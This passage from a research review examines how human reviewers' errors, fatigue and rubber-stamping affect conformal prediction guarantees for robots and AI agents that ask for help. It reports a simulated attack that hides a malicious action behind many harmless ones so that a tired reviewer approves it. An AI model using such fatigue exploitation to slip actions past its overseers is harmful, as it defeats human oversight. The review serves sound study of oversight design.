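*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same ceiling in a calculation of how much review 16 AI systems would need to audit clinical records. Each system gives a confidence with its verdict, and cases below a threshold go to a clinician. The success rate is the share of cases accepted without review times the system's accuracy on them, plus the share reviewed times the clinician's success rate. Chatrath and colleagues assumed several values for the clinician's success rate rather than measuring it. For each assumed value, they chose thresholds for 31 targets, up to 85%, and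 tested them on 375 new cases.

Lowering the assumed success rate of review from 100% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review from 39% to 76%. To make up for the reviewers' errors, the AI had to be more accurate on the cases it handled alone, which required a higher threshold and so sent more cases to review. At the 80% success rate, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target sent every case to a clinician. No combination in which the AI handled any cases alone reached a target above 77.5%.

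A designer can limit the loss by capping the help rate. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) adds a second calibrated limit, on the probability of asking, because a robot calibrated only for coverage may ask too often. With a 30% cap, an 85% target and a = 0.9, the guaranteed rate would be 82%. But if the model is weak or the instructions are often ambiguous, there may be no setting that meets both the target and the cap.

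### Several requests in one task

In a task with several steps, one wrong answer can be enough to fail. If a person answers each request correctly with probability a, independently of the others, the chance of getting all k requests right is $a^k$. With a = 0.95, this is 86% for three requests and 60% for ten. To get all ten right in 95% of tasks, the person would need to answer each one correctly about 99.5% of the time.

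For a whole task, the bound therefore needs the average number of requests per task, m, in place of the share of tasks with a request:

$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1-\varepsilon-m(1-a).$$

KnowNo's sorting robot asked an average of about 1.7 questions per trial (m), so with a 75% target and answers that are right 90% of the time (a = 0.9), the guaranteed success rate is about 58%. Replacing m with the share of trials that had a question, 92%, would give 66%, which is too high because many trials had more than one question.

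This bound holds even if the errors are not independent, because it assumes the worst case, in which every wrong answer makes a different task fail. If a person's mistakes cluster, for instance because they are distracted throughout one trial, fewer tasks fail for the same value of a.

In multi-step tasks, KnowNo's coverage guarantee stops applying after the first wrong answer, so coverage is less secure than in one-step tasks. The bound still holds because it already counts that task as a failure. But neither the bound nor the guarantee limits what the robot does next. It may ask for help again or continue confidently from the wrong situation.

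### Halts that become wrong actions

When the right option is missing from the set, a careless person may pick something from the list instead of halting the robot. This doesn't change the formal success rate, but it can greatly increase the number of wrong actions. In KnowNo's kitchen, 13 of every 100 plans were wrong. With attentive people, the robot would carry out a wrong plan only when it acted alone, so at most 13 times. If the person always accepted the first choice, the robot would carry out about 38 wrong plans, as No Help did, and the person would have approved 25 to 38 of them.

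In one-step tasks, one safety claim holds even when people answer carelessly. The robot acts wrongly without asking for help on at most a fraction ε of tasks, because this can happen only when its prediction set lacks the right option.

*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, has a guarantee of this kind. It scores the risk of each action the agent proposes and lets the agent execute those below a threshold. Calibration sets the threshold so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of proposed actions are both harmful and executed autonomously. People's answers do not affect this rate, because it excludes harmful actions that a person approves. A user could therefore keep the rate at 1% and still suffer much more harm by approving every action above the threshold.

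### Rubber-stamped answers as calibration labels

Coverage has held so far because the calibration labels were correct. This changes if the operator recalibrates on the answers people give while the robot is in use. Ren and colleagues envision a robot that collects calibration data at home from its user, who states their true intentions during calibration. An operator might then keep adding answers from later requests. Each time the user approved the model's first choice without checking it, the data would record that choice as correct even when it was wrong, making the model look more accurate than it is.

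The worked example with 20 calibration tasks and ε = 0.15 shows the effect. There the 18th score was 0.79, so the cutoff was 0.21. Suppose that the model's first choice was wrong in the five tasks with the highest scores, and that a person rubber-stamped all five. The score is one minus the model's confidence in the recorded label, so all five scores drop (the new values are invented):

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
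|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the right label | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Score with the rubber-stamped label | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The 18th score is now 0.57, so the cutoff rises to 0.43. The two bowls in the microwave example scored 0.44 and 0.41, so only the plastic one passes and the robot no longer asks. Only 14 of the 20 right labels meet the new cutoff, which suggests a true coverage of about 70%. Someone who checked the sets against the recorded answers would find nothing wrong, because 18 of the 20 recorded labels meet the cutoff. They would also see the robot asking fewer questions, which looks like an improvement.

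Much of the published research on noisy labels finds that they raise coverage rather than lowering it. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), Einbinder, Bates and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on the labels of a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. Coverage of the majority's labels rose from 90% to about 93%, and the prediction sets grew. A random error usually replaces the right label with one that the model rates poorly, which raises the nonconformity scores and lowers the cutoff for including a label in the set.

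Random errors also make a system more cautious if it can decline to act. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), randomly flipping 10% of the calibration labels cut the share of questions the system answered from 85% to 8.5%, and the system stopped exceeding its risk limit. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), randomly flipping 20% of an automatic checker's verdicts cut the share of cases the system acted on from 60% to 35%, and its error rate stayed below the 30% limit. However, the theory behind that limit concerns the verdicts the checker gives, so the system could meet the limit even if an overly lenient checker approved wrong answers.

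Rubber-stamping moves labels towards the options the model already favours. In the closest case that Einbinder and colleagues tested, examples of the rarest classes received the label of the most common class, as when annotators mark a rare medical abnormality as normal, and coverage fell. They also prove that under any kind of label noise, some scoring rule loses coverage. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) assumes nothing about how the labels became wrong and shows that coverage can rise or fall depending on the distribution of the scores.

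The available corrections don't suit rubber-stamped labels well, because a rubber-stamped label is whatever the model ranked first for that input. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) removes the coverage gap when errors are spread evenly over the labels and their rate is known. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) allows other patterns of error, but it assumes that the recorded label depends only on the correct label, not on the input.

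Einbinder and colleagues also describe a correction that works for any pattern of noise, provided the amount is known. The designer has to lower the error target by roughly that amount. If people approved the suggested answer to every calibration task in KnowNo's kitchen without checking it, about 38% of the labels could be wrong. That is more than twice the 15% error target, so the only safe setting would be to ask every time.

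Even careful answers make a biased calibration set. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns from human feedback only on the cases it defers. A robot that learned this way would recalibrate mostly on ambiguous tasks. If the answers were honest, this would lower the cutoff and the robot would ask more questions.

A second bias works in the other direction. People who choose from a set cannot choose an option the robot left out, so tasks whose right option fell below the cutoff are missing from the data. Suppose coverage is 85% and the operator has correct labels for every task except those. Recalibrating at 85% would then reduce true coverage to about 72% (0.85 × 0.85), and each further round would reduce it again. To prevent this, the operator has to find out the right option whenever a person halts the robot, and check some of the tasks the robot did alone.

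## Simulations of reviewers who tire

The bound 1 − ε − h(1 − a) treats help accuracy as a fixed number. If people answer less carefully the more often an agent asks, accuracy depends on the help rate, and the bound becomes

$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1-\varepsilon-h\,(1-a(h)).$$

Here a(h) is the person's average accuracy over a session in which the agent asks about a share h of its decisions. A stricter ε now adds requests and makes the answers to all the other requests less reliable.

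### How failures can fall and then rise

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions a day and would get 21 of them wrong on its own. It refers decisions to a human reviewer, starting with those it is least sure about. When the decisions are sorted from least to most certain and split into groups of 20, the groups contain 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1 of the agent's errors. The table compares a reviewer who tires with two whose accuracy stays constant all day. All the numbers are invented.

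| Requests | Agent's errors left | Average accuracy of the tiring person | Total failures, tiring | Steady at 95% | Steady at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | – | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 20 | 11 | 95% | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 40 | 6 | 92% | 9.2 | 8 | 10 |
| 60 | 3 | 88% | 10.2 | 6 | 9 |
| 80 | 1 | 83% | 14.6 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 77% | 23 | 5 | 10 |

When the reviewer tires, 40 requests give the fewest failures, and referring everything causes more failures than never asking. Going from 40 to 60 requests removes three of the agent's errors but adds four of the reviewer's. If the reviewer's accuracy had stayed at 92%, the 20 extra requests would have added 1.6 errors. The other 2.4 come from the drop in accuracy across all 60 requests.

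In general, write n(h) for the need rate among the next cases the agent would refer. More requests reduce failures only while

$$n(h) > (1-a(h)) + h\,|a'(h)|,$$

where a′(h) is the slope of the accuracy curve. The first term on the right is the chance of a wrong answer to the new request, and the second is the harm the extra load does to the other answers. Failures fall and then rise if this inequality holds at first and reverses before the agent refers everything.

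For a steady person the second term is zero, which leaves the break-even rule of Yu and colleagues. They prove that the best policy refers the cases with the largest expected saving first and stops when the saving reaches zero. In the example, referrals to a person who is steady at 95% never pass that point. Referrals to a person who is steady at 90% go slightly past it, because the agent's most certain decisions are more reliable than the person. So an optimum below full referral is not by itself evidence of fatigue.

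### The safest referral rate for a coding agent

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the approval of 125 actions by a coding agent, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should be blocked, and chose many hard cases on purpose. A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions at or above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action at request number ℓ is

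$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\; 1-0.02\cdot\max(0,\,\ell-C)\bigr).$$

The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C requests. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Capacity C | Safest referral rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
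| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even the best setting overloads the reviewer. With a capacity of 10, a referral rate of 64% means 80 requests, and the reviewer is at the floor for the last 30. Referring that many is still worthwhile because the guard's scores are poor. The guard had to refer nearly every safe action to let no dangerous one through unreviewed.

The optimum below full referral comes entirely from the formula. Turan's measure counts only dangerous actions that get through, so a needless request does harm only by using up attention. If reliability were fixed at any level above zero, referring everything would be safest. The formula also predicts most of the last column without the 125 actions. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, it would give about 61%, 52% and 36%. Turan acknowledges that the shape follows directly from the assumed reviewer and proposes a study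 with people to measure the real curve.

Under the same formula, an attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind harmless ones, with capacity set to 25. A guard that referred 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that referred 26%, the attack's success rate stayed at zero until about 100 harmless actions. The less cautious guard only delays the problem, and both eventually reach the reviewer's floor.

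These comparisons depend on the fatigue curve's assumed parameters as well as its shape. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approval prompts and found that the ranking of referral policies changed with the fatigue parameters.

### Learning when to stop asking

Turan's guard applies one threshold all day. A system could instead change its behaviour as the reviewer tires. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built one called FALCON for classifying images. They assume that the reviewer first warms up and then declines. After n referred cases, the chance of a right answer is

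$$w(n)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{n}{n_{\text{peak}}}\right)^2 & n\le n_{\text{peak}}\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{\,k(n-n_{\text{mid}})}} & n> n_{\text{peak}} \end{cases}$$

The simulated reviewer's accuracy starts at $w_0$, peaks after $n_{\text{peak}}$ cases and then falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$. The fall is half complete at $n_{\text{mid}}$, and $k$ sets its steepness. With the parameters of one of the paper's example curves and a session of 200 cases, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% by the tenth case, drops to 85% by the 75th and is about 72% by the 100th. In this model, the reviewer does not recover within a session, and hard cases are no more tiring than easy ones.

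FALCON sees each image together with the number of cases already referred, and decides whether to classify the image itself or refer it. It learns by trial and error. It earns a reward for each right final answer and a penalty if the number of referrals leaves a band the operator has set, such as 55% to 65% of cases. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four methods that assume a steady reviewer. Their summary score is the average accuracy over all referral rates, from none to everything. FALCON led the best rival by 0.9 to 3.0 points on four image collections. On one of them, CIFAR-100, they also varied the assumed fatigue:

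| Assumed reviewer | FALCON | Best rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 79.6 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 | 3.8 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4 | 67.4 | 5.0 |

When the reviewer's accuracy stayed above 80%, no mixture of human and machine decisions beat the better of the two alone. The condition above would suggest this, since the classifier was right on only 65% of the images. Under normal and rapid fatigue, mixtures did better than either alone. The assumptions make this likely. In the rapid case, the reviewer's accuracy starts above 90% and falls below 50%, so the classifier becomes the better judge partway through the session.

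The growing lead is harder to explain by better management of fatigue. In this model, a reviewer's accuracy depends only on how many cases they have already reviewed. The expected number of correct human answers is therefore the same for every policy that refers 100 cases in a session, whichever cases it refers and whenever it refers them. With the number of referrals fixed, a policy can do better only by leaving the machine cases it is more likely to get right. Knowing the fatigue curve should help mainly in choosing the number of referrals, which FALCON's operator largely sets in advance.

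In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) instead assume that the reviewer's accuracy changes with the position in the session, regardless of how many cases the system has referred. Asking less often doesn't keep the reviewer accurate under this assumption, but timing does matter, because the system can choose to ask when the reviewer is most accurate.

They built two versions. One learns a separate referral rule for each step of the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which has a memory and also takes as input whether the reviewer's last answer was right. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs, with simulated reviewers that follow the accuracy curves of three real annotators.

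| Annotator | Rule that ignores time | Separate rule per step | Network with feedback | Network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from learning the usual pattern in advance. Feedback on recent answers adds at most 0.4 points, or up to 0.6 when the reviewer has an unexpected lapse. Someone also has to check the reviewer's answers to supply this feedback, and a system that rarely refers cases may not detect that the reviewer has recovered.

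Mou and colleagues also replayed the three annotators' actual answers. The network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the rule that ignores time, although with 200 answers per person the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, it raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. AUROC is the chance that the system scores a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it. On abusive tweets with three invented accuracy curves, it gained 0.9 to 1.4 points.

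### Where the fatigue curves come from

The annotators' curves are real but highly selected. Mou and colleagues searched the records of 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 images, found 18 (0.7%) whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves, and chose three of them. Annotator 454 labelled about 120 images almost perfectly before their accuracy collapsed, and had failed the attention checks. Annotator 1004 had a brief lapse and recovered, which looks more like distraction than fatigue.

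The radiologist's curve is based on 117,402 hospital reports that Vosshenrich and colleagues analysed in 2021 to measure how closely residents' preliminary reports matched the final versions approved by senior staff. The match worsened over the working day, with some recovery around midday. Mou and colleagues converted this pattern to a realistic range of diagnostic accuracy, from 69.5% to 88.5%, and found the drift too small to change which cases the system should refer. They therefore enlarged the swings within each day three to six times and doubled the differences between days, describing the result as a stress test. It shows that their method can follow a strongly drifting reviewer, but it gives little reason to expect a benefit with ordinary radiologists.

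Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON using one measured decline in reviewers' performance. Cowley and Gale reported in 1997 that radiologists' recall on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON still outperformed the competing methods when the recall of a simulated reviewer of colon slides fell in the same way.

Larger records from routine work show less decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) covers 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women. The share of cancers they caught did not change over as many as 200 cases read without a 20-minute break. False alarms became rarer, and the share of women called back for tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The experts also sped up, from 74 to 55 seconds per case. They chose their own pace and breaks, but a person answering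 a robot's questions may not be able to.

Very long shifts look worse. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes ten residents who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies appeared in 2% of their reports in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. That one-point fall in accuracy is much smaller than the falls of roughly 20 to 80 points within a session assumed in the simulations. However, none of these radiologists was approving an agent's actions, and accuracy could decline more steeply in that task.

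### Moving a conformal threshold with the reviewer's load

None of the three systems is conformal. Turan lists conformal guarantees as future work, and the other two systems learn their referral rules without guaranteeing a success rate. A designer could still borrow their idea by having a conformal robot raise ε as requests pile up, so that it asks less often.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes a similar adjustment when reviewers are short of time. If requests arrive faster than people can answer them, the queue grows without limit, so the system raises its error level until reviewers can keep up. Coverage then holds at the adjusted level, so a user who asked for 85% might get 75% late in the day.

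This could still be a good trade. Suppose a tired person answers 70% of requests correctly and the robot asks for help on 67% of tasks. At ε = 0.15, the guaranteed success rate is 0.85 − 0.67 × 0.3, or about 65%. If raising ε to 0.25 cut the help rate to 40% and lifted the person's accuracy to 85%, the guaranteed success rate would rise to 69%, despite the lower coverage. A designer can't make this calculation without knowing the person's accuracy curve.

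Even the adjusted coverage can fail, depending on what causes the threshold to change. It holds if the threshold changes on a timetable fixed in advance. For example, if half the tasks use ε = 0.10 and half use 0.20, average coverage is at least 85%.

A threshold that responds to load is less straightforward, because load depends partly on the calibration. If the calibration tasks happened to give a low cutoff, the robot would ask more often and so reach the looser setting sooner. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that choosing the coverage level from the data invalidates the usual guarantee, and restores a valid one with confidence bands that hold for all levels at once. For KnowNo's one-step tasks, a simpler remedy is to fix two error levels in advance and calibrate each so that its coverage holds with 99% probability. Both then hold with at least 98% probability,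 and the robot can switch between them according to load, provided new tasks are independent of earlier ones.

The guarantee fails if the robot also uses the current task to choose ε. For example, once the person is tired, the robot could raise ε on each uncertain task until only one option remains. It would then always act on its first choice, like the No Help planner, whatever ε it reported.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, give a weaker guarantee that survives even this. Let $\tilde\alpha$ be the error level chosen after seeing the data. Their prediction sets satisfy

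$$E\left[\frac{P(\text{right option missing}\mid\tilde\alpha)}{\tilde\alpha}\right]\le 1.$$

On average, then, the true miss rate is no larger than the level the system reports. It can be higher on some occasions if it is lower on others. The method gets this property by comparing an option's nonconformity score with the average score, whereas ordinary conformal prediction uses only the score's rank. An option stays in the set if its score is less than $1/\tilde\alpha$ times the average of the calibration scores and its own.

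Gauthier and colleagues say that the sets are generally slightly larger, but how much larger depends heavily on the scoring rule. With the 20 calibration scores from the microwave example, KnowNo's rule could not exclude any option at an error level below about 43%. The robot would ask every time, so the reviewer would be spared no work. A rule that penalizes unlikely options more steeply would do better.

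A third approach updates the threshold from the person's answers. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm widens its range of plausible movements when the expert's movement falls outside it, and narrows the range slightly when the movement falls inside. With a 10% error target, each widening step is nine times as large as a narrowing step, so the two balance when one movement in ten falls outside. A correction accounts for steps on which the expert gives no feedback. Over a long enough run, the error rate approaches the target even if conditions change, but this guarantee doesn't apply to short periods.

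This method treats the expert's answer as the truth, so careless answers would distort it much as they distort calibration labels. Rubber-stamping would narrow the range and lead to fewer questions, while erratic answers would widen the range and lead to more. Zhao and colleagues saw the robot ask more questions when an expert switched from wiping in a straight line to a zigzag. The extra questions helped the robot learn the new movement, but they would add to the load that caused a tired person's errors.

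## Experiments in which people choose from a conformal set

The simulations assumed a level of human accuracy, but several experiments measured it by asking people to choose from a set of options given by a model. People labelled pictures and sentences, or fought an imaginary wildfire. None of the experiments involved robots, but their results are still the closest evidence on help accuracy.

### How often people find the right option

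Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, recruited 600 people online to identify photographs using a list of 1,000 labels. Each person labelled 16 images and earned a bonus of $0.25 per correct answer. One group had no help. Each of the others saw either the classifier's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal set with a coverage target of 95%. The researchers degraded some of the images with blur, snow or frost. Participants could ignore the suggestions and search the whole list.

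The table shows the results for people who saw conformal sets. "Easy" and "hard" refer to how well the classifier did on the image.

| Images | Average set size | Sets with the right label | Accuracy | Accuracy when the set had the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded, easy | 5 or 28 | 100% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Unaltered, hard | 8 | 90% | 74.2% | 71–82% |
| Unaltered, hard | 51 | 90% | 52.8% | 48–59% |
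| Degraded, hard | 30 | 90% | 45.1% | 39–50% |
| Degraded, hard | 91 | 90% | 51.1% | 46–57% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. It gives a range because people who searched the list could choose the right label even when the set lacked it, and the published accuracy doesn't separate those cases.

The first row measures help accuracy most directly. Every set contained the right label, but people failed to choose it about one time in five. The classifier's first choice was right on all of these images, and the display listed it first, so someone who always accepted the first label would have scored 100%. People who saw only the top label scored 89.6%. The need rate here was zero, so asking for help could not improve accuracy and might lower it.

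In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people, 50 in each of nine groups. The three tasks were naming household objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence, for example as an athlete or a political party. For each task, one group had no help, one saw the model's three most likely answers and one saw a conformal set. The top-three lists and the conformal sets had roughly the same coverage.

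The gains in the next table are effect sizes (Cohen's d), which express the difference in average accuracy between two groups in standard deviations.

| Task | Average set size | Coverage | Gain over no help | Gain over top three | Accuracy of the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 94.1% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 91.8% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 98.2% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

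Conformal sets helped people more than either alternative on all three tasks, but people using them beat the model's top prediction only on the object task. On the emotion task they were right 59.1% of the time, eight percentage points below the model.

People answered correctly on 59.1% of the emotion trials, and 91.8% of the sets contained the right answer, so when the set contained it, they chose it at most 64% of the time (0.591/0.918). They picked an option from the set on 92% of trials. Subtracting the 59% they got right and the 8% in which the set lacked the right answer leaves at least 25% of trials in which they picked a wrong option from a set that contained the right one.

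Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Participants did 20 practice trials, earned more for right answers and saw the correct answer after every trial. The emotion task also had two attention checks, and only one person failed both. The labels are partly a matter of opinion. For the comment "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you", the set contained admiration, approval and optimism. The correct answer was optimism, but a careful reader could easily have chosen approval.

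KnowNo's questions are easier to answer correctly because many are about what the person wants, so accuracy might be close to 100%. A software agent's question about which of three repairs will fix a fault is more like the questions in the experiments.

### Longer lists and harder cases

People are less accurate with larger sets, partly because models produce larger sets for harder cases. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people who saw no suggestions also did worse on the examples with large conformal sets. An agent that asks when its sets are large will therefore tend to ask about things that people also find difficult, unless it is unsure only about what the user wants.

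Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, separated the effect of set size from that of image difficulty. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, about 71 each, on 1,200 noisy photographs in 16 categories. For each photograph they built every set that their conformal method could produce, so the same image appeared with both small and large sets. Among images of similar difficulty, people were more likely to pick the right label from a smaller set. Set size made little difference on easy images, where people were nearly always right.

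Cresswell and colleagues also recruited another 50 people for the emotion task and gave them larger sets, averaging 2.77 options instead of 2.49, with the same coverage target. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% with the smaller sets. That difference could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points. At any given set size the two groups performed about equally well, and the second group did worse overall because it saw fewer one-option sets. This supports the aim of SOCOP, the scoring rule that favours one-option sets over a small average size.

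In the study by Zhang and colleagues, sets of 30 labels roughly doubled people's accuracy on hard, degraded images, while sets of 91 labels added nothing. The images differed between the two set sizes, and without suggestions people got 52.2% right in the 91-label case but only 23.6% in the 30-label case. These results look like an exception because people did slightly better with the larger sets, but the images shown with those sets were easier.

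### Having to choose from the set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested whether people should be allowed to reject every option in the set. The strict version of their system made people choose from the set, while the lenient version added "Other" and let them pick any of the 16 categories. In both versions, people could choose freely if the set was empty. People were right 76.0% of the time without suggestions, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time.

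The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive coverage level. This is somewhat surprising, because the strict rule guarantees a mistake whenever the set lacks the right label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by counting answers in the lenient version. People chose the right label when the set lacked it less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained it. The count is suggestive, but some of those wrong answers were probably other labels in the set, which the strict rule would also have allowed.

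People in the other two studies could choose answers outside the set but seldom did on ordinary material. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, they chose from the conformal set on 95% of trials for objects, 92% for emotions and 99% for names. The stated coverage was 94%, 92% and 98%. These rates are close, but that doesn't show that people left the set when it lacked the correct answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 90% of people given conformal sets took all their answers for unaltered images from the sets, compared with 48% for degraded images.

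These experiments don't show that a robot should force its user to choose a listed plan. They count every wrong label as equally bad, but a robot's user can halt it when every listed plan is wrong. A strict rule would remove the option to halt, and the experiments don't measure how much that option is worth.

The strict version does resemble a conformal robot in another way, because when the set contains only one option, the person has no decision to make and the result is the same as if the machine had acted alone.

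### The coverage level that suits the person

A user of KnowNo chooses an error target, which determines the cutoff. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead looked for the coverage level at which a person who must choose from the set is most often right. Higher coverage makes the set less likely to omit the right option but leaves more wrong options to confuse the person.

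To estimate that confusion, they start from records of the mistakes people make without help. Write $m_{yz}$ for the probability that a person answers $z$ when the right label is $y$. If the set $C$ contains $y$, their model predicts that the person chooses it with probability

$$\frac{m_{yy}}{\sum_{z\in C} m_{yz}}.$$

Suppose people shown a blurred image of a dog say "dog" 70% of the time, "cat" 20% and "bear" 10%. If the set contains only dog and bear, the predicted accuracy is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. The model assumes that removing "cat" leaves the ratio of "dog" to "bear" answers unchanged. It also implies that adding any number of labels nobody would choose does not lower accuracy.

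With $N$ calibration examples, the method has only $N$ cutoffs to search, because the cutoff must be one of their scores. For each cutoff, it builds the sets for a separate group of labelled examples and averages the predicted accuracy, counting it as zero when a set omits the right label. It then keeps the cutoff with the highest average.

In simulations, accuracy rose and then fell as the permitted error rate increased. More accurate simulated people did best with a lower error rate and larger sets, since they had less trouble with the extra options. On a collection of small photographs, the simulated person was right 94.7% of the time alone, and the three classifiers were right between 92.8% and 96.4% of the time. Together they reached about 99%. No real person used the system, so these figures depend on the formula.

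The later study found the best coverage level from people's actual answers, trying different levels in turn and dropping those that were clearly worse. To learn faster, it assumed that a person who finds the right label in a large set would also find it in any smaller set that contains it, and that a person who misses it in a small set would miss it in any larger one. Under this assumption, a single answer gives information about many levels. The levels found this way produced higher accuracy than the one chosen with the 2022 formula, so the formula did not fully capture how people choose.

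An invented example shows how the best coverage level can conflict with an error target. Suppose that at 98% coverage the lists are long, and people choose the right option 80% of the time when it is listed. At 92% coverage the lists are shorter, and they choose it 90% of the time. If people decide every case, overall success is 78% at 98% coverage (0.98 × 0.8) and 83% at 92% coverage (0.92 × 0.9), so a user who asked for a 2% error rate would get the worse result. Extra help requests are one reason a stricter target can backfire. Longer lists are another, and they can have this effect even if the number of requests stays the same.

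Even the best level can give a lower success rate than the user wants. In the invented example, neither setting comes near 98%. A designer who needs a guarantee about final outcomes would have to include the person's errors in the calibration.

### Narrowing a sequence of actions

The experiment closest to an agent's work is a wildfire game. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play ten games each. The player sees a forest on a 10 × 10 grid and chooses one burning tile to extinguish at each step. An AI agent scores the burning tiles, and the player may choose only among those whose scores are within a set margin of the best. A margin of 0 leaves almost no choice, and a margin of 1 allows every burning tile.

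Players did best with a margin of about 0.1. Their average reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing without restrictions and 2.31% better than the AI agent's. The second gain is small but statistically significant, and notable because the agent was a much better player than the people. People evidently had useful knowledge that was not reflected in the agent's scores, and it helped when the system kept them from choosing the moves the agent rated worst.

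These sets were not conformal, so they had no coverage guarantee. The researchers chose the margin entirely by how well people and the agent performed together. They used one margin for every situation in a single toy game, and the best margin could differ elsewhere.

Other recent work also adapts the help to the person. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* cites an experiment in which people were more accurate with sets built by a greedy algorithm than with standard conformal sets. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, studied when to show people extra information, such as a model's prediction, if the system can do so in only a limited share of cases. Their rule shows it where they expect it to reduce human error most. In two user studies, the rule could improve on letting people decide when to see the information,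 although the advantage varied by task. Their analysis suggests that people may follow advice less when it arrives automatically than when they request it, and a robot's list of options also arrives unrequested.

### Why coverage does not tell a person what to do

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* gives a theoretical reason to expect imperfect choices. It considers a doctor who examines a photograph of a patient's skin. Suppose the set contains psoriasis and melanoma. It would look the same whether the probability of melanoma was 5% or 50%. A doctor who had a reliable probability could weigh the harm of missing a cancer against that of an unnecessary appointment, but a doctor who has only the set needs some other rule.

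One rule is to prepare for the worst option in the set, which would mean treating every patient whose set includes melanoma as a possible melanoma case. Prediction sets suit people who want the best worst-case result. Others might pick the most likely diagnosis from experience, or guess. Coverage is the same under all of these rules, but the number of right decisions and the harm from wrong ones differ.

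Coverage is an average over all examples, but people can also easily misread it as the probability that the set on the screen contains the answer. Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, for example, read that there was a 92% probability that the answer was among the listed options. A robot's user sees a list only when the robot asks for help, so an 85% guarantee doesn't mean that 85% of the lists they see contain the right plan.

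The paper's objections also apply to the experiments. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, and a sensible decision can count as wrong if an unlikely diagnosis turns out to be true. When some of an agent's options are much more dangerous than others, a person with 90% accuracy could do more harm than one with 80%.

### No study varied the number of requests

None of these experiments tested whether people choose less carefully when an agent asks more often. Cresswell and colleagues set 100 trials for the object task and 50 for the other two. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone 16 images, and each player in the wildfire study played ten games. People also had to respond in every case, so no group worked with an agent that handled most cases itself and interrupted only occasionally.

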